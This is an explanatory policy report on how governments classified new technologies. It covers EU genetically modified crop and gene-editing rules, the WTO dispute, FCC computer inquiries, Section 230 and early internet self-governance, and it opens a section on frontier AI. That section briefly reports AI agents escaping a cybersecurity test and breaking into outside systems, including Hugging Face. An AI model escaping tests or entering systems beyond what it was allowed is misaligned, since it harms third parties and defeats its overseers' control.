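| Beet | Late-season weed mass and fallen seeds between a third and a sixth of those in the conventional half | Fewer |
| Spring oilseed rape | Late-season weed mass and fallen seeds between a third and a sixth of those in the conventional half | Fewer butterflies |
| Maize | 82 per cent more weed mass late in the season and 87 per cent more fallen seeds | More at some times of year |
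| Winter oilseed rape | Similar numbers overall, with fewer broad-leaved weeds and more grasses | Fewer |

In beet and spring rape, the GM crop left about 20 per cent fewer seeds in the soil, so the effect could build up over a rotation. But springtails, tiny animals that feed on decaying plants, tended to do better in the GM halves, where farmers sprayed later and left more dead weeds behind.

The results for maize differed because conventional growers relied on atrazine, a persistent weedkiller that left little alive. The EU decided to withdraw atrazine in October 2003, the month the first results came out, which threatened to make the comparison obsolete. A reanalysis found that, even without atrazine, GM maize would still be better for weeds than conventional maize, but by a smaller margin.

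In March 2004 the environment secretary, Margaret Beckett, announced that Britain would oppose growing the GM beet and oilseed rape under the management used in the trials, and would accept the maize with conditions. Bayer, which owned the maize, dropped it within weeks and blamed the conditions. The government had also run a public debate, and just over half of the nearly 37,000 people who returned a form said they never wanted GM crops grown in Britain. These people had chosen to take part, so they did not represent the country, but companies could still see that public opposition was strong.

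The evaluations were probably the best experiment a government commissioned in this dispute, and they undercut the idea that the process matters. The harm came from how thoroughly farmers killed weeds. A conventionally bred beet that tolerated the same spray would have had the same effect, and nobody would have asked its breeder for a trial. Sugar-beet researchers later showed that farmers could keep more weeds in a GM field by changing when they sprayed. Wildlife also often differed more between crops than between GM and conventional versions of the same crop, so a farmer might do more damage by switching from oilseed rape to maize, which requires no permission, than by switching to a GM version.

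Supporters of the European approach can reply that the trigger was still useful because it let officials ask about a farming practice before it spread, which they can rarely do with ordinary varieties.

### The rules that ended the halt

The EU replaced its 1990 directive with *Directive 2001/18/EC* (2001). It kept genetic modification as the trigger for regulation and gave governments common principles for assessing risk, including indirect effects from changes in farming. Consents would last no more than ten years, and companies had to monitor their crops after sale. In 2002 the EU set up the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which advises on risk but does not decide whether to approve products. EFSA filled a gap the Commission had identified in 1996, when no independent body could settle scientific disputes between national authorities.

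Two regulations of 2003 dealt with labelling and traceability. Each business that handles a GM product must tell the next business what the product is and keep records for five years. Sellers must label food if GM material makes up more than 0.9 per cent of an ingredient. At or below that level, food needs no label if the GM material is authorised and its presence is accidental or unavoidable. The threshold allows for the mixing of grain from different farms, which the StarLink recall had shown happens easily.

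Labelling also depends on the process. Oil from GM soya needs a label even if refining has removed all the new DNA and protein, so that no laboratory could tell it from other oil and inspectors have to rely on the paperwork, but milk from a cow fed on GM soya does not. American regulators would object that shoppers learn nothing from the oil's label about what is in the bottle. Defenders of the rule answer that people may care how their food was produced, as buyers of free-range eggs do.

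The five blocking countries now had the rules they had asked for, but several governments still would not vote for approvals. CORDIS's *Member States fail to agree on new GM authorisation* reported that national representatives failed to agree in December 2003 on importing Bt11, an insect-resistant sweet corn. Ministers deadlocked in April 2004. In May the Commission ended the moratorium by authorising the sweet corn for ten years, using a power it had not used for years. It could do so because the Council had neither adopted nor opposed its proposal (*Commission authorises import of canned GM-sweet corn under new strict labelling conditions*, Times Higher Education).

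The pattern has held. In June 2005 ministers rejected all eight of the Commission's proposals to lift national bans (European Commission, 2005). In 2015 the Commission conceded that decisions without the member states' backing, meant to be exceptional, had become the norm. That year the EU let member states forbid growing GM crops without claiming a safety risk, and 19 of the 28 asked for all or part of their territory to be excluded.

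The effect fell mostly on farmers. *Monitoring Insect Resistance to Bt Maize in the European Union* counted 159 insect-resistant maizes that companies could import as grain, but only two that farmers had ever been allowed to grow. One was Ciba-Geigy's, which has been off the market for years, and the other is Monsanto's MON810. *Impacts of the EU GMO regulatory framework for plant genome editing* describes how BASF withdrew a potato approved in 2010 for industrial starch because it lacked buyers, and how a court then annulled the approval because the Commission had not followed the correct procedure.

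### The case at the World Trade Organization

In May 2003 the United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO). American farmers had lost nearly all their maize sales to Europe because they could not keep unapproved varieties out of their shipments. Their own groups estimated that these sales had been worth about $300 million a year. The EU denied that it had a moratorium on approvals and argued that each application was slow for different reasons.

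The WTO's panel circulated its ruling in September 2006. It found that a general moratorium on approvals had existed from June 1999 until at least August 2003, when the panel was set up. The WTO's agreement on food safety and on animal and plant health requires governments to complete their approval procedures without "undue delay", and the panel found undue delay both in the moratorium and in 24 of the 27 individual applications it examined.

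The panel rejected both of the EU's reasons for the delays, that its old law had been inadequate and that the science was still developing. Under the agreement, a government that is unsure may be cautious, and it can refuse an application or approve it with conditions or for a limited time, but it cannot stop deciding. The panel also ruled against the bans that six countries had imposed on approved products. The EU's own scientists had already assessed those products, so the governments could not claim there was too little evidence, and they had no risk assessment that supported a ban.

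The panel declined to decide almost everything the public was arguing about. It did not rule on whether GM foods are safe, or on whether they are "like" their conventional counterparts, which is how trade law frames the equivalence dispute. Nor did it examine whether the EU may require approval before sale, or whether the precautionary principle has become a general rule of international law. That principle, which the EU wrote into its treaties in 1992, allows governments to act against a possible serious harm before they have proof of it.

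Neither side appealed, and approvals had resumed two years earlier, so the ruling changed little in practice. Its lesson for other regulators is that a moratorium may be easier to defend when officials decide on one and give reasons that others can challenge than when they leave applications unprocessed.

### Why Europe and America diverged

A popular explanation is that Europeans no longer trusted their regulators after BSE, while Americans trusted the FDA. It fits the dates, since Monsanto's weedkiller-tolerant soya got European approval in April 1996 with little fuss and the maize ran into trouble that summer. But it does not explain why Europe had chosen a process-based trigger in 1990, or why Austria was among the most hostile countries.

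American trade officials suspected that Europe's objections to GM crops were protectionist. Commercial interest probably explains why governments gave way on imports but not on cultivation better than it explains why they objected at all. European farmers had less to gain than American ones from the early GM crops, and an import ban would have suited some of them. But European companies lost as well, including the Swiss firm Ciba-Geigy and German, French and British firms with crops waiting. The EU also went on importing huge quantities of GM soya because its livestock farmers needed the feed.

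Greater caution alone does not explain Europe's rules, though some attribute them to the precautionary principle. In *The Politics of Precaution* (2012), the political scientist David Vogel found that the United States was stricter than Europe on many health and environmental risks until about 1990, when the positions reversed. The principle also does not tell officials which risks to worry about. The ministers who required an assessment of every gene-spliced plant exempted seeds that breeders had irradiated with gamma rays.

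Sheila Jasanoff, the Harvard scholar who criticised Asilomar's narrow agenda, compared the United States, Britain and Germany in *Designs on Nature* (2005). She argued that each country had its own settled way of deciding whom to believe on technical matters, which she called its "civic epistemology". Americans expect rival experts to argue in public, in hearings and in court, and to produce numbers. Britons have relied on the judgement of respected people with a record of public service. Germans want a committee that represents every relevant body of opinion. The three countries also defined biotechnology differently. American officials treated it as a source of products, the British treated it as a process whose effects needed watching, and Germans argued over a whole programme of collaboration between science, industry and the state.

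Unlike the others, her account explains why BSE did so much damage in Britain, where the system rested on trusting particular people who turned out to be wrong. It also explains why Britain responded with an unusually public experiment. It explains timing less well, because national habits change slowly and cannot account for why the halt began in 1998.

These explanations usually understate the importance of the voting rules. In the United States, an opponent of a GM crop had to persuade an agency or a court that the law forbade it, whereas in the EU five of the 15 governments could withhold the required majority indefinitely. Public hostility came first, and where it became strong, a few ministers could act on it. Polls have also found plenty of suspicion of GM food among Americans, but they had no comparable way to turn it into a veto.

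### Gene editing

Gene editing posed the opposite problem for the process trigger, because it need not leave any foreign DNA in a plant. A group of French organisations led by the Confédération paysanne, a small farmers' union, went to court over weedkiller-tolerant varieties and argued that the exemption for mutagenesis should not cover the newer methods. On 25 July 2018 the EU's Court of Justice agreed. It reasoned that the legislators had exempted techniques with a long safety record, and that methods developed since 2001 had none.

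The ruling followed the text closely, with an odd result. A breeder could irradiate seeds, cause a great many unknown mutations and sell the best plant freely, but another who made one of those mutations deliberately had to submit the full dossier. Inspectors could not enforce this distinction, because no laboratory test can show which of two plants with identical DNA was edited.

In 2021 the Commission concluded that the old rules were not fit for these plants, and in July 2023 it proposed a new law. Parliament and the Council argued for nearly three years, much of it over patents, before adopting the *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026) on 17 June 2026. It covers targeted mutagenesis, which changes the plant's own DNA at chosen sites, and cisgenesis, which adds DNA only from plants that breeders could cross with the crop. Plants with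 genes from other kinds of organism, such as Bt maize, stay under the old rules.

| | Category 1 | Category 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Which plants | Those with limited changes that nature or a breeder could also have produced | All other plants made with these techniques |
| What the developer must show | That the changes fall within set limits | That the plant is safe, under an adapted risk assessment |
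| Labelling | Seed only, plus a public database | Seed, food and feed |
| Can a state forbid cultivation? | Not under the GMO rules | Yes |
| Organic farming | Not allowed | Not allowed |

In category 1, a developer using targeted mutagenesis may replace or insert up to 20 letters of DNA at a time, or delete any number. No stretch that codes for a protein may have more than three such changes. The whole plant may have up to 20 changes for each basic set of chromosomes it carries, which allows 40 in maize, with two sets, and 120 in bread wheat, with six.

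Much like the 14-day limit on embryo research, these numbers give officials a rule for gene editing that they can check without judging risk. But the numbers measure how much DNA has changed, not what the change does, and a small deletion can switch off an important gene. Supporters reply that ordinary breeding constantly produces such changes without any review. That is true, but it leads back to the question of whether ordinary breeding is the right standard.

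The legislators considered a plant's intended traits as well as the numbers. A plant intended to tolerate weedkiller, or to make a known insecticide, goes into category 2 however small the edit. They explained that careless use of weedkiller-tolerant crops can produce resistant weeds or heavier spraying "regardless of the breeding technique". The British field trials arose from the same concern, and the law now addresses it by trait. Yet the exclusion applies only to edited plants, so a company that breeds the same tolerance by conventional means faces no such check.

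EUbusiness' *EU final go-ahead to new GMO techniques for plants* describes the law as a shift towards judging plants by their final genetics instead of how they were made. That is about half right, because the technique still brings the developer into the system, and the finished plant then determines how much she has to prove. Critics think the legislators conceded too much. *New GMOs* (2026), a statement published by EUbusiness, accused Parliament of failing farmers, consumers and breeders, since shoppers will see no label on category 1 food. On patents, breeders got a voluntary code of conduct, an expert group and a promise of further study. Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti (2026), in *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU*, object to other things, including the exclusion of some traits and the lack of an equivalent route for edited animals and microbes.

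The law entered into force on 16 July 2026 but will not apply until 17 July 2028. The Commission must first specify what a developer has to submit to prove that a plant belongs in category 1, and its *Implementation Strategy for Regulation (EU) 2026/1388* schedules those rules for early 2028. The Commission took evidence in September and called a conference in Brussels for 3 December. Until the law applies, a European breeder who edits one letter of a tomato's DNA still needs the same kind of authorisation that Ciba-Geigy needed for its maize.

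## The internet: telephone service, publisher or neither?

By the mid-1960s, American customers were buying services that combined computing with telephone communication. The telephone company was a regulated monopoly but the computer industry had no regulator, so communications officials had to decide what kind of service a computer provided when connected to a telephone line.

In the 1990s judges faced a second classification problem. When a subscriber posted a false accusation on a computer bulletin board, courts had to decide whether the company running the board was more like a newspaper, which is legally responsible for what it prints, or a bookshop, which seldom knows what is in the books it sells. People worried that a monopoly would squeeze out its rivals and, later, that users would harm one another, rather than that computer networks would expose their neighbours to radiation or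 infection.

### Computers on the telephone line

People had to travel to use early computers, but during the 1960s customers began to reach them by telephone line. Stockbrokers looked up prices, airlines processed reservations, and banks rented out their machines' idle hours. Blevins (2016), in *The FCC and the "Pre-Internet"*, describes how the telephone and computer industries had grown up under opposite rules. Computer companies could sell what they liked, but the Communications Act of 1934 treated a telephone company as a common carrier, a business that must serve everyone on reasonable and equal terms, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) supervised its prices.

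The FCC opened its first Computer Inquiry in November 1966, three years before researchers connected the first machines of the ARPANET, the military-funded network from which the internet grew. The FCC asked whether it should regulate companies that sold computing over telephone lines, and whether telephone companies should be allowed to sell computing themselves. It received thousands of pages of comments and hired the Stanford Research Institute to summarise them.

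The commissioners answered in March 1971, by four votes to three. They chose not to regulate data processing because many firms already sold it and others were free to enter the market. Communications stayed under the 1934 act. A telephone company could sell data processing only through a separate subsidiary with its own accounts, officers, staff and equipment, so that it could not pass its computing losses on to captive telephone customers.

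Services that combined communications with data processing were hard to classify. A computer might store a message from one branch office and pass it to another, as a telegraph company would, and also work out the payroll. The FCC called such services "hybrid" and asked which function was the main one. History of Computer Communications' *AT&T and Computer Inquiry I 1970-1971* records that the FCC counted storing and forwarding messages as communications. It also quotes a remark that the ARPANET would have had to operate as a common carrier if it had been offered commercially to the public.

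The test was soon outdated because it assumed a large central computer at one end of a line and a simple terminal at the other. After Intel introduced the microprocessor in 1971, manufacturers could put computing power into the terminal. AT&T, which ran most of the country's telephones, wanted to offer a terminal called the Dataspeed 40 that could be classed as either communications or data processing. A 1956 antitrust settlement confined AT&T to communications, so it could sell the terminal only if regulators classed it that way.

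### Basic and enhanced

The FCC opened a second inquiry in 1976. Its first draft had three categories, and the FCC later admitted that people had criticised every element of them. In 1980 it settled on two. An appeals court upheld the decision in *Computer & Communications Industry Ass'n v. Federal Communications Commission* (1982), noting that the FCC had given up looking for an "enduring line of demarcation" between communications and data processing. Officials now asked what the customer was buying instead of how much processing a computer did.

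A basic service was pure transmission, in which the customer's information came out as it went in. An enhanced service was anything more. Under the rule, a service was enhanced if it used computers in any of three ways:

- to act on the format, content, protocol or similar aspects of what the subscriber sent;
- to give the subscriber additional, different or restructured information;
- to let the subscriber interact with stored information.

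Officials no longer had to weigh one function against another, because any enhancement was generally enough to make a service count as enhanced. Basic services kept the full set of common-carrier duties, and enhanced services had none.

| Service | What happens | Category from 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| A telephone call | The network carries the voices unchanged | Basic |
| Voicemail | A computer stores a message and the subscriber retrieves it | Enhanced |
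| E-mail | The provider's computer stores messages until the user collects them | Enhanced |
| The call from a home modem to an internet provider | The telephone company carries the signal unchanged | Basic |
| The internet access that the provider sells | The provider's computers convert, fetch and store data | Enhanced |

Whether e-mail was regulated depended on the wording of the test. Under the 1971 test, a commercial e-mail service looked like message switching, which the FCC regulated. Under the 1980 test, it was unregulated because it stored messages. The categories worked together in dial-up access, where the customer bought telephone service from one company and internet access from another. In an FCC staff paper, *The FCC and the Unregulation of the Internet*, Oxman (1999) compares the telephone line to an oil pipeline and the internet provider to a refinery part of the way along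 it.

FCC staff knew that the new line might not last. In Marcus Spectrum's *Net neutrality*, one of them recalls that an early draft of the decision began "with an air of finality we now decide". He pointed out to the drafter that technical change had already undone the first inquiry.

The 1980 decision also required telephone companies that owned their own lines to sell plain transmission to competing data services on the same published terms that they gave their own services. Cannon, an FCC lawyer, sets out the rules and the reason for them in *Where Internet Service Providers and Telephone Companies Compete*. An internet provider was both the telephone company's customer and its competitor, and a monopolist could easily ruin such a customer by charging it more or connecting it late.

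### The exemption from access charges

A long-distance telephone company pays the local companies at both ends of a call by the minute. In the early 1980s these payments, called access charges, also helped keep local service cheap. Data services also used local lines to reach customers, so in 1983 the FCC had to decide whether they should pay like long-distance companies. It treated them as ordinary business customers, who paid a flat monthly fee for each line and nothing for incoming calls.

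If the charge had been one cent a minute, someone who spent an hour a day online would have cost the provider an extra $18 a month, nearly as much as the $20 that American providers typically charged for unlimited access in the late 1990s. Providers would have had to pass the cost on, probably by charging customers by the minute.

In June 1987 the FCC proposed ending the exemption, but then kept it, saying that the industry was "entering a unique period of rapid and substantial change". Local telephone companies complained for years afterwards that internet providers used their networks just as long-distance companies did.

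Oxman compares the result with Britain, where internet users paid by the minute for the local call. In 1998 American internet providers took in more than $15 billion, against about $4 billion for the whole of Europe. The exemption may explain some of this gap, but it cannot explain all of it, because American households already had flat-rate local calls and American businesses could lease lines more cheaply. The exemption also required a regulated industry to favour an unregulated one, so it is an odd example of government staying out of the way.

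### An old definition meets broadband

Congress rewrote communications law in the Telecommunications Act of 1996. AEI's *The Telecommunications Act of 1996 at 30* (2026) describes how legislators undid the 1956 settlement and the 1982 court order that had broken up AT&T, and wrote detailed rules to help new companies compete with the local monopolies. They also put the FCC's two categories into statute under new names. Basic service became "telecommunications service", the transmission of information of the user's choosing without change in its form or content. Enhanced service became "information service", the "offering of a capability" to create, obtain, store, change, retrieve or use information via telecommunications. Cannon points out that the 1982 order had defined "information service" in essentially the same words.

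At first the definitions fitted. More than nine in ten online households used dial-up, and the typical internet provider owned no wires. In its *Report to Congress* (1998) the FCC concluded that companies selling internet access did not provide a telecommunications service. The same year it classified DSL, which sends data quickly over an ordinary telephone line, as telecommunications. Nobody in the industry objected, because one company usually sold the line and another sold the access.

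Cable companies then began to sell both together over wires they owned. In 2002 the FCC classified this as a single information service. The Supreme Court upheld that view in 2005, by six votes to three, in a case about a small provider called Brand X that wanted to use the cable companies' lines. The majority found the word "offering" ambiguous. Courts at that time deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law, so the majority did not have to decide whether the FCC's reading was the best one. Justice Antonin Scalia, dissenting, compared the FCC's reading to a pizzeria's claim that it does not offer delivery, even though it will bake a pizza and bring it to your house.

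The classification mattered in disputes over how providers treated traffic. In 2008 the FCC found that Comcast, a large cable company, had secretly slowed its customers' file-sharing. A court threw out the FCC's order in 2010 because the agency lacked authority. The FCC then wrote general rules against blocking and discrimination, known as net neutrality. In 2014 the same court struck down most of them because they treated providers as common carriers, which the FCC had said they were not. Officials who wanted to stop a company from slowing a rival's traffic therefore first had to show that broadband resembled a telephone service.

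| Date | Who decided | Broadband is |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Supreme Court, upholding the FCC's 2002 decision on cable | An information service |
| 2015 | FCC under President Obama | A telecommunications service |
| 2017 | FCC under President Trump | An information service |
| 2024 | FCC under President Biden | A telecommunications service |
| January 2025 | Federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit | An information service |

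Courts upheld both the FCC's 2015 and 2017 decisions, although they contradicted each other and the statute had not changed. In June 2024 the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies and find the best reading of a statute themselves. The Sixth Circuit did so in *In re MCP No. 185* (2025) and ruled against the FCC.

The judges relied on the phrase "offering of a capability". They reasoned that a broadband company need not process information itself to provide an information service, if it gives customers the ability to retrieve information, for example from Netflix's computers. The FCC objected that this would make the telephone an information service too, since a caller retrieves information from a friend. The judges answered that "information" in the statute means something recorded, and that a thought in the friend's mind is not recorded until she speaks. They agreed that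 voicemail involves stored information, but treated it as an extra that does not change what telephone service is.

The court's historical argument is strong, because the FCC treated internet access as unregulated when Congress adopted its categories in 1996. But that classification assumed that access providers used regulated lines owned by other companies, as they usually did at the time. Blevins, writing before the ruling, complained that advocates of deregulation overlook this assumption. If a provider that owns its line is also classified as unregulated, no company has the duties of a carrier on that line.

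The FCC's reading also had a weakness, because Congress designed common-carrier law to regulate telephone monopolies, including their prices. The FCC had to waive most of those requirements to make the category workable for broadband. Under the statute, officials had either a full set of telephone rules or almost none, and neither suited the narrower question of whether a provider may slow down a competitor.

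Public interest groups asked the full Sixth Circuit to reconsider the ruling and lost in March 2025. In August they decided not to go to the Supreme Court, though they called the ruling "spectacularly wrong", according to Law360. In *Sixth Circuit Rejects FCC Authority Over ISPs* (2025), EPIC, a privacy group, regrets that the FCC also lost a power that came with the telephone-service category, to stop providers from selling customers' locations without consent. California still enforces its own net-neutrality law.

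### Bookseller or newspaper?

Defamation law already had rules for everyone who handles a false statement. A newspaper is liable for a libel in a reader's letter almost as if it had written the letter. A bookseller or library is liable only if it knew, or had reason to know, what the book said. The Supreme Court explained why in a 1959 obscenity case, reasoning that if the law punished booksellers for books they had not examined, they would stock only what they had read.

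CompuServe, an early online service, carried a daily newsletter called Rumorville about people in journalism. A contractor managed the forum where it appeared, another firm wrote it, and CompuServe had no chance to read an issue before subscribers could. Cubby, which was launching a competing newsletter, sued CompuServe over statements in Rumorville. In 1991 a federal judge in New York compared CompuServe to a library or a newsstand and ruled in its favor because it neither knew nor had reason to know of the statements.

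Prodigy, a rival service, advertised itself as suitable for families. It published rules for its bulletin boards, used software to catch offensive words and appointed leaders who could delete messages. In 1994 an anonymous user accused the brokerage Stratton Oakmont of fraud. The firm, two of whose leaders later pleaded guilty to fraud, sued Prodigy. A New York state judge ruled in 1995 that Prodigy was a publisher because it had chosen to control its content, although it received some 60,000 messages a day, too many for it to read them all.

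Each judge applied the old categories sensibly, but the results gave companies a bad incentive. A company that tried to clean up its boards became responsible for whatever it missed, while one that ignored what its users wrote was safe. In 1995 the congressmen Christopher Cox, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, proposed a remedy, which the House approved by 420 votes to 4. It became Section 230 of the Communications Act through the same 1996 legislation that defined information services.

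Congress barred anyone from treating an online service as "the publisher or speaker" of information that somebody else provided. It also protected services that remove material in good faith. A company could therefore edit other people's material without taking on a newspaper's liability for it. The protection did not extend to federal criminal law or intellectual property, and in 2018 Congress added an exception for sex trafficking.

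The wording of Section 230 left open whether a company could still be liable, as a bookseller is, once it knew about defamatory material. In 1995 someone posted advertisements on America Online for T-shirts joking about the Oklahoma City bombing, and gave the telephone number of Kenneth Zeran, who had nothing to do with them. Strangers telephoned him with threats. Zeran complained repeatedly, more advertisements appeared, and he sued. In 1997 a federal appeals court held that a distributor is a kind of publisher, so Section 230 protected the company even after he complained. The judges feared that liability after notice would lead companies to delete anything that drew a complaint. In 2020 Justice Clarence Thomas questioned whether the statute gives that much protection.

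### What immunity did

The lawyer Jeff Kosseff titled his history of the provision *The Twenty-Six Words That Created the Internet* (2019). The best argument for his title is that a site for reviews or videos accepts far more posts than its staff could read, whereas a newspaper can check the few letters it prints each day. A company also has to pay lawyers even for cases it wins, and a new one could not afford many cases. Complaints are also an easy way to silence people. A restaurant could send a threatening letter about each bad review, and a site that faced liability would usually take the review down.

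American copyright law offers a rough test of this argument. Under a 1998 statute, an online service that hosts infringing material keeps its protection only if it removes the material promptly after a proper notice. The European Union adopted a similar condition for illegal content in general in 2000. YouTube grew very large under the copyright rule, so a platform can grow despite a duty to respond to complaints. But copyright owners have also sent many mistaken and abusive notices, as the judges in Zeran's case had predicted. The evidence suggests that complete immunity made the industry grow larger and faster, but that the industry would still have developed under conditional immunity.

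Critics say immunity removed any duty to ask about harm. Matthew Herrick complained to Grindr, a dating app, about 100 times that a former boyfriend was impersonating him and sending men to his home and workplace. More than a thousand came. He argued that Grindr had designed its product without a way to stop this, but in 2019 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of his main claims. Judges usually dismiss such cases at the start, before the company has to produce evidence about what it knew or what a safeguard would have cost. The law professor Danielle Citron and the writer Benjamin Wittes have proposed protecting only companies that take reasonable steps against unlawful uses they know about. Courts would then have to decide which steps are reasonable, a judgment Congress had wanted to spare the industry in 1996.

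### Suing over the design

Plaintiffs have since argued that a company immune for what its users say should still be liable for the product it built. A federal appeals court accepted this argument in 2021, in a case about a Snapchat feature that displayed a user's speed and allegedly encouraged teenagers to drive too fast. The parents who sued did not need to rely on anything anyone had posted.

Courts disagree about whether Section 230 protects software that recommends posts. In 2024 the appeals court in Philadelphia held that TikTok's recommendations were the company's own speech and so were not protected. The case was about a ten-year-old girl who died after attempting a choking "challenge" that the app had shown her. In February 2025 another appeals court reached the opposite conclusion about Facebook's recommendations, in a suit by the daughter of a pastor murdered at a Charleston church.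 In July a New York court, by three votes to two, dismissed claims that recommendations had radicalised the man who killed ten people at a Buffalo supermarket.

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million to a young woman who said she had become addicted to their products as a child. The judge had let the case go forward on features such as endless scrolling, but not on the content of users' posts. The companies' best reply is that nobody would become addicted to an endless feed of dull posts, so the content must be causing the harm. This is persuasive about recommendations, which are hard to judge without looking at what the software recommended, but less so about notifications sent to a child at two in the morning, which a jury can assess without reading them.

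Legislators have moved in the same direction. California forbade companies to give children "addictive feeds" without a parent's consent, and in September 2025 a federal appeals court let most of that law stand. The Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, requires platforms to remove intimate images published without consent, including computer-generated ones, within 48 hours of a valid request. Platforms had until May 2026 to set up a procedure for handling these requests. For this one narrow kind of content, Congress returned to judging companies as booksellers had been judged, by what they did after they knew about the material.

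### Self-governance with the state behind it

In July 1997, President Bill Clinton's administration set out its general policy in *A Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*. Its first principle was that the private sector should lead. Governments should avoid undue restrictions and, where they had to act, should provide a simple and predictable legal environment. The administration encouraged industry to write its own rules on privacy, and said it would reconsider if those rules did not work. AI companies have since signed voluntary commitments too, while governments that might otherwise legislate looked on.

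In 1998 the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, surveyed some 1,400 websites to test self-governance on privacy. More than 85 per cent of the commercial sites collected personal information, but only 14 per cent said anything about what they did with it. Congress passed a law protecting children under 13 that year. By 2000 most sites posted some kind of notice, but only about a fifth of a random sample even partly met the Commission's four standards of notice, choice, access and security. The commissioners voted three to two to ask for legislation. The surveys were a sound test, but the poor results did not lead to a general privacy law for business. A new chairman dropped the request in 2001, and Congress has never passed such a law.

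Domain names were a harder case because somebody has to keep the master list matching names to computers. Jon Postel, a computer scientist in California, had managed much of this work under government contracts, and the company Network Solutions had the sole right to register names ending in ".com". In 1998 the Commerce Department handed coordination to a new non-profit corporation, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN). Its founders meant it to represent the engineers, businesses and users who depended on the system.

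ICANN soon had to write a regulatory question of its own, about people who registered famous trademarks in order to sell them back. Under a policy it adopted in 1999, a trademark owner must prove three things:

1. The name is identical or confusingly similar to the trademark.
2. The holder has no right or legitimate interest in it.
3. The holder registered the name and is using it in bad faith.

A panel decides on written submissions and can cancel the name or transfer it. Everyone who registers a name in the main domains agrees to this by contract, so the policy works across borders without a treaty. Critics noticed that the trademark owner chose the organisation that supplied the panel. Michael Geist, a Canadian law professor, found in 2001 that owners won 83 per cent of cases before a single panellist and 60 per cent before three. Some of that gap probably arose because name holders with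 weak cases seldom paid for a larger panel.

ICANN was also less private than it looked, because the Commerce Department kept the power to approve changes to the master list until 2016. The law professor Michael Froomkin argued in 2000 that the government was making policy through a private company and so avoiding the public procedures that bind an agency. When ICANN moved towards a ".xxx" domain for pornography in 2005, the department passed on objections from the public and asked for a delay. The domain opened in 2011.

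The third measure was a moratorium on some taxes, which left people free to use the technology. In October 1998 Congress barred states and cities for three years from imposing new taxes on internet access, or taxes that singled out online commerce. Many states had not worked out how to tax a sale with no shop, and Congress appointed a commission of 19 officials and business leaders to find an answer. By 2000 the commission had failed to reach the two-thirds majority it needed to make formal recommendations on the main tax questions.

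Congress renewed the ban anyway and made it permanent in 2016. Online shops had been able to skip sales tax because of an earlier Supreme Court decision about sellers with no premises in the buyer's state, though people often credit the ban. The court overturned that decision in 2018. A moratorium on a laboratory experiment leaves scientists impatient for an answer, but internet companies benefited from this one and had no reason to hurry.

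### Did an absence of regulation build the internet?

Congress declared in Section 230 that the internet had flourished "with a minimum of government regulation". In its 2017 broadband order, the FCC likewise credited a "light-touch" approach. Oxman makes the claim most carefully, arguing that the FCC believed it had the power to regulate data services but chose not to, so anyone could start an online service without filing prices or asking permission. The history of e-mail supports him, since a commercial provider might have had to do both under the 1971 test.

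Those services ran over lines whose owners had to follow detailed rules. AT&T's published terms forbade customers to attach any device that the telephone company had not supplied. Thomas Carter, a Texan inventor, sold the Carterfone, which linked mobile radios to the telephone, and AT&T threatened its users with penalties. In 1968 the FCC struck down the restriction. AT&T then allowed outside devices, but only through its own protective equipment, which buyers found expensive and slow to arrive. In a 1970 report, the National Academy of Sciences agreed that uncontrolled connections could harm the network, but advised that technical standards with enforced certification would be another acceptable way to protect it.

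The FCC adopted that approach from 1975. A manufacturer that showed its device met published technical limits could sell it to anyone. Officials kept the legitimate question of whether a device harmed the network, but no longer let a company that sold competing devices answer it. Home modems reached the market this way. Oxman thinks the internet probably could not have developed without the rule.

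Blevins argues that the FCC's less famous decisions did more for the internet than the Computer Inquiries, whose main rules arrived only in 1980, when data services were already growing. By then the FCC had let customers share and resell lines, and had licensed new carriers such as MCI to compete with AT&T. He compares the telephone network to roads and data services to cars, and says the FCC regulated the roads so that people could build cars. Cannon (2003), in *The Legacy of the Federal Communications Commission's Computer Inquiries*, gives the inquiries more credit but accepts that they did not invent the internet.

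Blevins is convincing about the 1970s. For the 1990s, when millions of households went online, the 1983 exemption and internet providers' freedom from telephone rules probably mattered as much as anything he describes. On either account the government was hardly absent, and the Defense Department and the National Science Foundation had also paid for the early networks.

In 1999 the FCC declined to make cable companies open their lines to competing internet providers, and Oxman advised officials not to regulate bottlenecks that had yet to appear. The years that followed are the nearest thing to a test of this approach. At the time, more than 6,000 providers sold dial-up access over the lines of telephone companies, which had to carry their calls. Cable companies had no such duty, and in 2005 the FCC released telephone companies from most of their obligations on broadband. As customers left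 dial-up, most of the independent providers disappeared, and many American households were left with one or two companies to choose from.

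## Frontier AI: which models are dangerous, and who tests them?

Officials who argued over whether e-mail resembled a telephone call knew what e-mail did, but nobody knows in advance what a frontier AI model will be able to do, including the company that trains it. The developer adjusts billions of numbers inside the model until it predicts text well, then has it practise tasks such as writing software. Practice at repairing programs also makes the model better at finding flaws that attackers could exploit, and the developer learns how much better by testing the finished model. Customers may discover further abilities after release, because better instructions, extra tools or many copies working together can all improve what the same model can do.

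Regulators usually start by asking what a product is for. A drug company tells the FDA which disease its drug treats, and the agency asks for evidence about that use. A general-purpose AI model has no single use. The FDA can review a model that reads X-rays, and bank supervisors can examine one that scores loans, but until recently no agency had the job of asking whether the underlying model could help someone shut down a power grid. The developer also held most of the evidence, owned the computers needed to produce more of it, and employed many of the people who could interpret it.

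Models can also do harm before they are sold, and rules that take effect when a product goes on sale come too late to prevent this. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own, escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. Anthropic, Google and Meta also reported that their models had entered outside organisations' systems during tests.

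Since 2023 governments have asked which models should come under special rules, what those models can do, whether developers keep their promises and, most recently, how fast development may go.

### Counting operations

Legislators first chose computing power as the trigger. Training a model takes a huge number of additions and multiplications, and models trained with more of them have generally been more capable. A developer can estimate the total before training starts, and an official with access to the records can check it by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and running time. For example, 20,000 chips that each do a million billion useful operations a second would take about 58 days to reach 10^26 operations, a 1 followed by 26 zeros.

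| Rule | Threshold | What the developer owes |
|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (October 2023, revoked January 2025) | 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Reports to the government on training, security and safety tests |
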